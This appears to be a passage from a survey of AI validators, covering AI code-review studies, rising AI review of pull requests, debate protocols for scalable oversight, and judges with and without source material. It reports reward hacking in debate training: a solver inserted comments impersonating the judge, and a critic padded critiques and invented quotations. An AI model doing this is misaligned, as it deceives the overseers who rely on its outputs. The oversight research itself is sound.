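The agents usually found the right file but often failed to diagnose the bug. Across the six strongest models, they opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported something about that file in 80.2%, and correctly diagnosed the bug in 56.2%. Some failures came from accepting the author's claims. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said it worked. Anthropic removes the agent's prose from auto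 mode's input to avoid this problem. A code reviewer can't discard the description so easily, because it needs to know what the change is supposed to do.

The instructions also affected how many bugs the agents caught. The standard prompt limits reviews to important findings. When Yang and colleagues requested a fuller list ranked by severity, the share of bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 caught in its top five findings rose by five to six percentage points, at roughly 10% higher cost. It had apparently left out real bugs to keep its reviews short. The new prompt made little difference to Opus 5, which already wrote longer lists.

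Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there are visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explains about 20% of the performance gap. Reviewing the private code also requires knowledge of the company's own systems, which the models can't have learned in training. By contrast, the models may well have trained on the open-source projects, and perhaps even on the later bug fixes. A company should therefore expect worse results on its own code than the headline score.

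### Patches that had already passed their tests

Many teams run automated tests first, so a reviewer's main contribution is to catch what the tests miss. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this on 90 *patches* (small code changes) that AI agents had written to resolve issues in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. After running stricter tests and rechecking every label, Shen and colleagues classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

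Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. They had the issue description and the project's code, and they could write and run their own tests. Each review had to end in a pass or a fail.

| Model | Error | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | False acceptance | 67% | 47% | 45% |
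| | False rejection | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | False acceptance | 65% | 60% | 49% |
| | False rejection | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | False acceptance | 78% | 64% | 51% |
| | False rejection | 6% | 20% | 11% |

At every setting, the models accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. All three accepted fewer wrong patches at higher effort, though Opus barely improved beyond medium. Reviewing patches this way before merging would still help a little. By Shen and colleagues' count, the stricter tests reject 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary ones. With that mix, 83.3% of submitted patches would be correct, compared with 91.2% of those Opus accepted at high effort. About a third of the patches it rejected would also be correct.

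These rates may make the reviewers look worse than they are. The stricter tests come from the project's official repair, so they can require behavior that the issue never mentioned. Shen and colleagues had a model compare each failing test with the issue. The model judged that the issue didn't require the tested behavior for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, and clearly required it for only six. Opus at high effort accepted eight of the other 23 patches, or 35%. That sample is too small to show whether more effort helps. No person checked the model's judgements, so the true rate is uncertain.

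In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the model described the defect but passed the patch anyway. Codex's gate for tool calls made a similar mistake when it approved actions that it had recognized as unauthorized. The reviewing model, though, may have reasonably decided that the defect was unrelated to the issue.

Remembering the official repair didn't seem to help either. Opus accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where its memory of the repair appeared to influence the verdict, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have accepted patches because they resembled the repair it remembered, though the issues it remembered may also have been harder to review.

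### Why the results differ so much

Opus 5 missed 28% of the bugs in CRBugBench, while the newer Opus 5.5 accepted at least 45% of the wrong Django patches. An important reason for the difference is that an earlier check had already removed the most visible errors from the Django patches.

Suppose programmers submit 100 faulty changes, 80 with obvious bugs and 20 with subtle ones. A reviewer that catches 90% of the obvious bugs and 40% of the subtle ones will stop 80 of the 100. Now suppose automated tests run first and stop 75 of the obvious bugs and five of the subtle ones. The reviewer receives the remaining five obvious and 15 subtle bugs and catches about half of them, even though its ability hasn't changed. Between nine and ten faulty changes get past both checks. Since each check misses 20% on its own, only four would get past both if their misses were unrelated.

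CRBugBench contains a milder version of this effect, since Opus 5 did worse on the bugs that had already got past human reviewers.

The two studies also score reviews differently. CRBugBench gives credit for mentioning a bug, while Shen and colleagues count whether the model rejects the patch. Across their nine settings, reviewers named the tested defect in 52% of reviews of wrong patches, but named it and also rejected the patch in only about 30%. If a team lets an AI adviser decide which patches are merged, some of the bugs it mentions will probably get through.

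Reviewers do far better on buggy code that has not already passed an earlier check. In Farrag (2026), *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, six models reviewed short Python and Java programs from public benchmarks and accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. False acceptance rates of 1% and 45% can both be accurate for current reviewers, so neither is very informative unless we know where the bad code came from.

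### Running the repair instead of the program

A reviewer that can run code won't necessarily test the proposal. Farrag also had OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review 300 of these short programs with permission to run them. The agent accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct, or 18%.

The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program under review with its own repair and ran only the repair. It ran the original program only once. Every review in which it ran commands ended in a rejection, which suggests that it had usually decided to reject the program before running anything.

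A working repair doesn't show that the original code was broken. Suppose the agent suspects that a correct sorting function fails on empty lists. It rewrites the function, runs its own version on an empty list, gets the right answer and reports a bug. If it had also run the original on an empty list, it would have seen that the original worked.

Some of the 26 rejections may have been justified, because the labels contained errors. Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier check of the labels. Correcting the labels lowered the six models' false rejection rate from 16.0% to 5.9% with the prompt that asked for an explanation and a repair.

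A team could guard against this mistake by requiring the reviewer to supply an input on which the submitted program fails, then using ordinary code to run the program on that input. In Shen and colleagues' study, 216 of the Claude reviewers' 232 rejections included similar evidence, either a specific input with its output or a command with its result. Someone would still have to decide whether the output was wrong, which was the difficulty with the 32 disputed patches.

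### AI on both sides of a pull request

Both the proposer and the validator of a code change are increasingly AI products. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public records from January 2024 to April 2026 for the signatures these products leave on their work. They identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The same product had written and reviewed the code in 208,145 of them, most often Copilot. A different product had reviewed the code in 45,269, and a few thousand had both kinds of review. The combined total rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

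These counts don't show how well the reviews worked. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no record of which changes contained bugs, and they couldn't tell whether a person had reviewed the same code. One product may also use several models, so when a product reviews its own code, the model reviewing the code may not be the one that wrote it.

Three of the four AI reviewers in the comparison wrote 58–65% more comments, on average, on code from their own product. This is weak evidence against favoritism, because the pull requests weren't matched for size, language or project, and a few with very many comments produced most of the difference.

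### More changes than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company to study how human review changes when AI increases output. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal in April 2026, and by then AI was writing about 90% of its pull requests.

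| | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment provides no evidence that anyone read the code closely, though a careful reviewer may also have nothing to say about a good change.

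He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work didn't rise, and a rough check found no unusual number of bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes. This is decent evidence against an immediate disaster. However, teams revert only the errors they notice, and people at this company were examining a smaller share of the code. These measures also don't capture whether the program is gradually becoming harder to maintain. In CRBugBench, human reviewers were better than the agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs.

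AI review doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume elsewhere either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulty of keeping up. The interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they are already overloaded, which would hide some of its benefit in a survey.

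People also appear to be paying less attention to code in open-source AI research projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, which suggests that it comes from a few very active contributors rather than a general neglect of AI-written code.

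Late in He and colleagues' study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Yang and colleagues would allow skipping human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences, because the agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that aren't visible in the diff. Ordinary code could enforce part of such a rule by checking the size of a change and which files it touches, so that the reviewing model wouldn't decide when a person needs to look.

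## Debate before a judge who knows less

A code reviewer has to find a flaw before deciding whether it matters. In a *debate*, a second AI model looks for flaws, and the judge only has to decide which model is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. An opposing model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The code's author traces the function on that input and gets the right value. The opponent disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function. The code's author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

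Both debaters are proposers with opposed interests, and the judge is the validator. The judge's verdict can commit a system to one of the two answers. In training, the verdict determines the reward instead, so the model learns to give answers that win debates.

### The 2018 protocol

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced the method. Their simplest version has five rules:

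1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximize its own chance of winning.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

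The debaters never list everything relevant, such as beaches and temperatures. They follow one line of argument, and a debater who abandons it, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses. If both always choose their strongest reply, this line is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is better by watching one game, without being able to judge the moves.

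Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say only experiments can show where it holds.

Debate was intended mainly for training. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate. Like Constitutional AI, debate used this way makes bad proposals rarer but does not check each one before it reaches the user. A team that wants that check has to hold a debate before each commitment.

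### Halving the dispute

A debate can be short even when the argument is long. Suppose Alice claims that an account that opened empty holds $50,000 after 1,024 transactions. It holds $49,900; Alice counted transaction 700, a $50 deposit, as $150. The judge has time to check only one transaction. In each round, Alice states the balance at the midpoint of the disputed transactions, and Bob says which half contains the error.

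| Round | Alice gives the balance after transaction | Correct? | Bob disputes transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The judge reads transaction 700, sees $50, and rules for Bob. Alice couldn't have avoided this by giving different midpoints. If the balance at the start of a stretch is right and the one at the end is wrong, at least one half must contain a false step, whatever balance Alice puts between them. If Alice's total had been right and she had given correct midpoints, each of Bob's objections would have ended at a correct transaction.

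Each extra round doubles the length of argument the judge can handle, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million steps. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers and for checking a long physics simulation. The simulation has to be deterministic, because otherwise the midpoint has no single correct state.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that if a circuit of $s$ logic gates can answer a yes-or-no question, then some debate about it lets the judge decide after reading at most $\log s + 3$ bits. With logarithms to base 2, that is 13 bits for 1,024 gates and about 23 for a million.

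### What a limited judge can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. To apply it, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

If a single prover gives this judge a written proof, the judge can decide the problems in NP, the class where every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a company may ask whether a van can make all its deliveries in under 100 miles. Finding a route may be hard, but anyone can add up the length of a proposed one.

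With a debate, the same judge can decide the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes everything in NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. The obvious written proof would need a winning reply to every move the opponent might make, and the number of possible games is enormous. In a debate, the two sides play one game, and the judge checks that they followed the rules and counts the score.

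In symbols, Alice's claim about a question $q$ is true if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on until $H$ rules for Alice. Every PSPACE problem can take this form with a polynomial number of statements. (A single prover can also reach PSPACE if the judge asks random questions, as in the interactive proofs described earlier, so debate's advantage here is only over written proofs.)

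The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never errs about the final position. For this reason, Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Later theory, including *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question, so a mistake that people make consistently counts as the right answer.

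### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the account example, Bob could work out every balance. Real debaters have limited computing power, and they may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

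The standard illustration uses a number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims it is prime, splits the range where the smaller factor must lie into halves, and says neither half contains a factor. Bob knows one of these statements is false. To tell which, he would need to know roughly where the factor is, and RSA encryption relies on this being hard to find. For a 2,048-bit number, the debate would need about 1,000 halvings to reach a single number that the judge could test by division, and Bob would have to guess correctly each time. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning her wouldn't expose it.

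The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because an honest debater may need one too, and a dishonest opponent can then say that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or flawed, the judge finds that nearly every step it checks is correct, while one debater says the argument probably holds and the other says it probably doesn't. Always siding with the argument would mean accepting some flawed arguments, and always siding with the objection would mean rejecting some sound ones.

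Barnes and Christiano admit that the factoring trick would be easy to recognize, but they could find nothing distinctive about the obfuscated arguments in their physics debates. Their general recipe for such an argument is to support the answer with a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, and to repeat this many times. If the answer is wrong, the debater soon has several plausible false claims to build on.

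They concluded that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough to be searched for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. Two later protocols use these approaches.

### Complete arguments and robust ones

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced *doubly-efficient debate* in 2023. It removes the recursion by requiring a debater to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a pull request, this would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. The opponent can then find a faulty step by reading the text, and the judge checks only that step.

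The name refers to the work done by both the debaters and the judge. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the debaters' work grows polynomially with the size of the question, and the judge needs only a sublinear number of human judgements, meaning the number grows more slowly than the computation in dispute. The drawback, which *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, is that a model's own reasoning can be short while a version that people can follow is too long for the model to produce.

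*Prover-estimator debate*, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the recursion but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of looking for the false one. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward only if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she stated. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

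Suppose Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that all ten are empty. Bob answers that each range has a 90% chance of being empty but that they can't all be empty. Alice picks a range. It is probably empty, in which case Bob's estimate was 10 percentage points too low. If Alice splits that range into ten, Bob's next error will be only about one point. Because neither can find the factor, Alice can't find a large error in Bob's estimates and earns little.

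Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using somewhat more computing power than Alice, can always produce probabilities that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. A dishonest prover therefore gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

The price is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. An honest Alice is sure to win only if the argument is *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, at every step,

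$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

A small $\rho$ means that modest doubts about the parts of an argument cause only modest doubt about its conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If each study has a 2% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an 8% chance of changing. An argument that needs all 50 of its studies to be right has a $\rho$ of 50, so with the same 2% chance of error per study, the chance of its conclusion changing could be as high as 100%.

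The 1,024 transactions are an unfavorable case because every one of them matters. Each halving has a $\rho$ of 2, since an error in either half can make the total wrong. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ after $d$ rounds, which is 1/2,048 for ten rounds. Bob's errors have to be smaller than this. The bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of the error he may make, so the bound exceeds four million operations. Reading all 1,024 transactions would take less computation. The protocol saves work only when $\rho$ is well below the number of subclaims in each round.

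The protocol rejects a true answer if the only arguments for it are unstable, so the remaining mistakes are false rejections. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from how the original defined stability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the protocol by training two copies of a one-billion-parameter model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. The models settled into uninformative play or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, and truthful argument did not emerge. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method. But they tested only one very small model, so they can't rule out that it was too weak to play well.

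### When the judge can't see the text

In the first experiments, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few of its pixels. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Later researchers used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters have the text, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

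Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then found that judges of such debates were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win.

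Debate is especially useful here because an opponent can quote a relevant passage that a single adviser could leave out. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors in human consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

However, these judges would have done better still with access to the text. The experiments show that debate helps bring out hidden evidence, which matters when a document is too long to read. They don't show that it helps a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

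### When the judge reasons less well

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested both situations with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the adviser was assigned a side. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the text, but this second comparison gave mixed results on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic.

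Consultancy is a weak baseline when the adviser's side is assigned. A judge who always believes the adviser is then right only half the time. If the adviser instead defended its own answer and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would also be right 90% of the time. When the models could choose their sides, judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran a fairer comparison of consultancy and debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer. In consultancy, the proposer defended the answer it had actually produced, while in debate a critic could agree or disagree with that answer. They gave correct and incorrect answers equal weight when scoring the judge.

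| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, debate cut the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the false rejection rate about the same. The critic gave the judge something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

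In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also checked the answer less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. A team could test for both problems before relying on a debate. With only five pairs, this explanation is just a reasonable hypothesis.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, so this form of debate is hard to distinguish from AI code review with a second reader of the comments. But the debaters argued freely about problems the judge could see in full, rather than narrowing a long argument down to one step. The result therefore provides little evidence about that narrowing, which is what gives debate its power in theory.

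Some judges may do better when advisers work together instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together. For one pair of advisers, this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones. A weak judge may find it easier to check an agreed chain of reasoning than to choose between two skilled arguments.

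### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects. In the main test, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people began with a false belief.

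Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% that guessing would give, so answering at random the second time would also have raised its accuracy. The final 57.6% isn't clearly above 50%. With only 80 to 90 people in each group, chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between the final scores.

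Combining several people's answers worked better. Majority votes went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it, although Carro and colleagues calculated this from existing answers rather than running a separate experiment. People who had read a debate were right about 61% of the time overall and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, so a gate could accept only confident verdicts and escalate the rest.

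Debate didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (which may be chance), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so the arguments had more opportunity to mislead them than to inform them.

### Training against a judge

If the judge's verdict sets the reward, the proposer can improve its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic prevents it. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training.

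The model being trained wrote a solution as the solver and a short critique as the critic. The judge then gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was right. If six of the eight favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to insert comments written to look like they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

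With a critic, these tricks didn't take hold, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with the true answers as the reward. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a team that can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training and needs a method whose results don't get worse if training runs too long.

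The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. Without a length limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by late in training it rarely conceded.

When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning, the critic went further and invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal from the solver then raised accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached without rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals useless, but they weren't training the debaters, and their critics had no reward for inventing objections.

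It is less clear whether the critic also has to be trained. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers to each of 28 questions and selecting those the judge preferred. On programming problems, stronger selection made the answers worse when the judge worked alone, and adding a critic fixed this. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver gave no benefit. The results may differ because long training lets a solver discover tricks that work on a fixed critic across many questions, which Arcadia's method can't reproduce.

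### What an opponent supplies

An ordinary validator, such as an AI code reviewer, may miss a flaw because it is less capable than the proposer or because it gains nothing from looking harder. A debate opponent is usually as capable as the proposer and is rewarded for winning, so it has a reason to keep looking. It also tells the judge where to look. Someone who reads a single chatbot's answer and asks follow-up questions has no such opponent and, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes, is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

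The same reward makes the opponent's objections unreliable, so the judge has to check them, which can be a serious limit. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues based the critic's reward on the true answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict.

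An opponent doesn't help catch an error that it shares, and in most of these experiments both debaters are the same model. Suppose Bob also reads transaction 700 as $150. His balances match Alice's at every midpoint, so he has no reason to dispute the total. If the rules force him to object, he can only pick a half at random each time, and he has a one in 1,024 chance of reaching the misread transaction. Otherwise the judge checks a correct transaction and accepts the $50,000 total. The judge could have read the $50 deposit correctly in a few seconds, but neither debater would have pointed to it.

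## What the validator must be shown

A more skilled judge would also have accepted the wrong total, because it would not have seen the deposit. A validator can use only the information it receives and the information it already has. If that information doesn't distinguish a good proposal from a bad one, the validator has to treat them alike.

We can put a number on this limit. Suppose a good proposal and a bad one look identical to a validator, and it accepts proposals that look like this with probability $q$. Its false acceptance rate on them is $q$ and its false rejection rate is $1-q$, so the two add up to 100% whatever $q$ is. Making the validator stricter only trades one error for the other. If 20% of all bad proposals look exactly like 20% of all good ones, then the overall false acceptance rate $a$ and false rejection rate $r$ satisfy

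$$a+r\ge 0.2,$$

even if the validator makes no mistakes on the rest.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from a set of AI answers in which people had marked the errors. A user asked what it usually costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge model that read only this answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs. But one of the passages gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, and the same judge flagged the answer once it had the passages. Even a builder who knew the price couldn't have caught this error from the answer alone, because the answer is a claim about what the passages contain.

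A validator needs the information that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one. The proposer may already have that information, as the assistant did here, because it had retrieved those passages itself.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on seven public datasets. Their *informed* judge received the material the output had to respect, such as a source article, and their *blind* judge did not. The model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

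LLM-AggreFact is a dataset of claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Judges are scored on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims they flag and the share of supported claims they leave alone. Guessing scores 0.5. On 1,100 claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 0.587 without the document. Three judges are too few to show that no model could do better without the document, but a stronger model would still have to guess what it contained.

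A blind judge can also err by rejecting too much. When it checked summaries of news articles without seeing the articles, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. The article greatly reduced false alarms, but a team that measured only the share of errors caught would have concluded that it made the judge worse.

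The source helped most when the evidence of an error lay entirely outside the output, where the judge caught on average 21 percentage points more errors with the source than without it. When the evidence lay entirely in the output, the judge caught 10 points fewer with the source. Most of that decline came from translations out of English, where Kumar and colleagues suspect that the source distracted the judge from faults in the translated text. A judge may also make little use of the source it is given. On summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

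### A little of the right material

The judge needed little of the source to catch most errors. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. It caught 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. It also made slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance.

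With those sentences removed and the other 89% of the source kept, the judge still caught 87% of the errors. But its false complaints nearly tripled, which suggests it was flagging almost anything it couldn't confirm. A wrong source had a similar effect in another test. Given passages retrieved for a different question, the judge made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones.

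Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only a few points. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for each complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 with almost no downside. This is easy to copy, and it also lets anyone reading a complaint check it against the cited sentence.

### When the proposer acts on bad feedback

When an agent uses the reviewer's reasons to revise a blocked proposal, as Codex does, those reasons work as advice, so a validator that lacks information can damage a proposal that was fine. Kumar and colleagues measured this by giving a judge's complaints to the model that had written the output and letting it revise once. They did most of the scoring with ordinary code or an answer key rather than another judge.

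| Feedback before the revision | Instructions: constraints met | Factual questions: answers correct | Arithmetic: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Perfect checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

In the test on following instructions, each task contained constraints that a program can check, such as a length limit. The blind judge's feedback led the models to repair 90 constraints and break 331. A bare request to revise led them to repair 98 and break 56, so the feedback prompted no more repairs and caused nearly six times as many broken constraints. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of other edits. In a smaller test with repeated rounds, the share of constraints met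 fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

This blind judge saw only the response, and few teams would build a check that way. A more realistic version also saw the user's request but not the constraints, as happens when a company puts its rules in a background prompt that the validator never receives. Its feedback still lowered the share of constraints met by eight percentage points.

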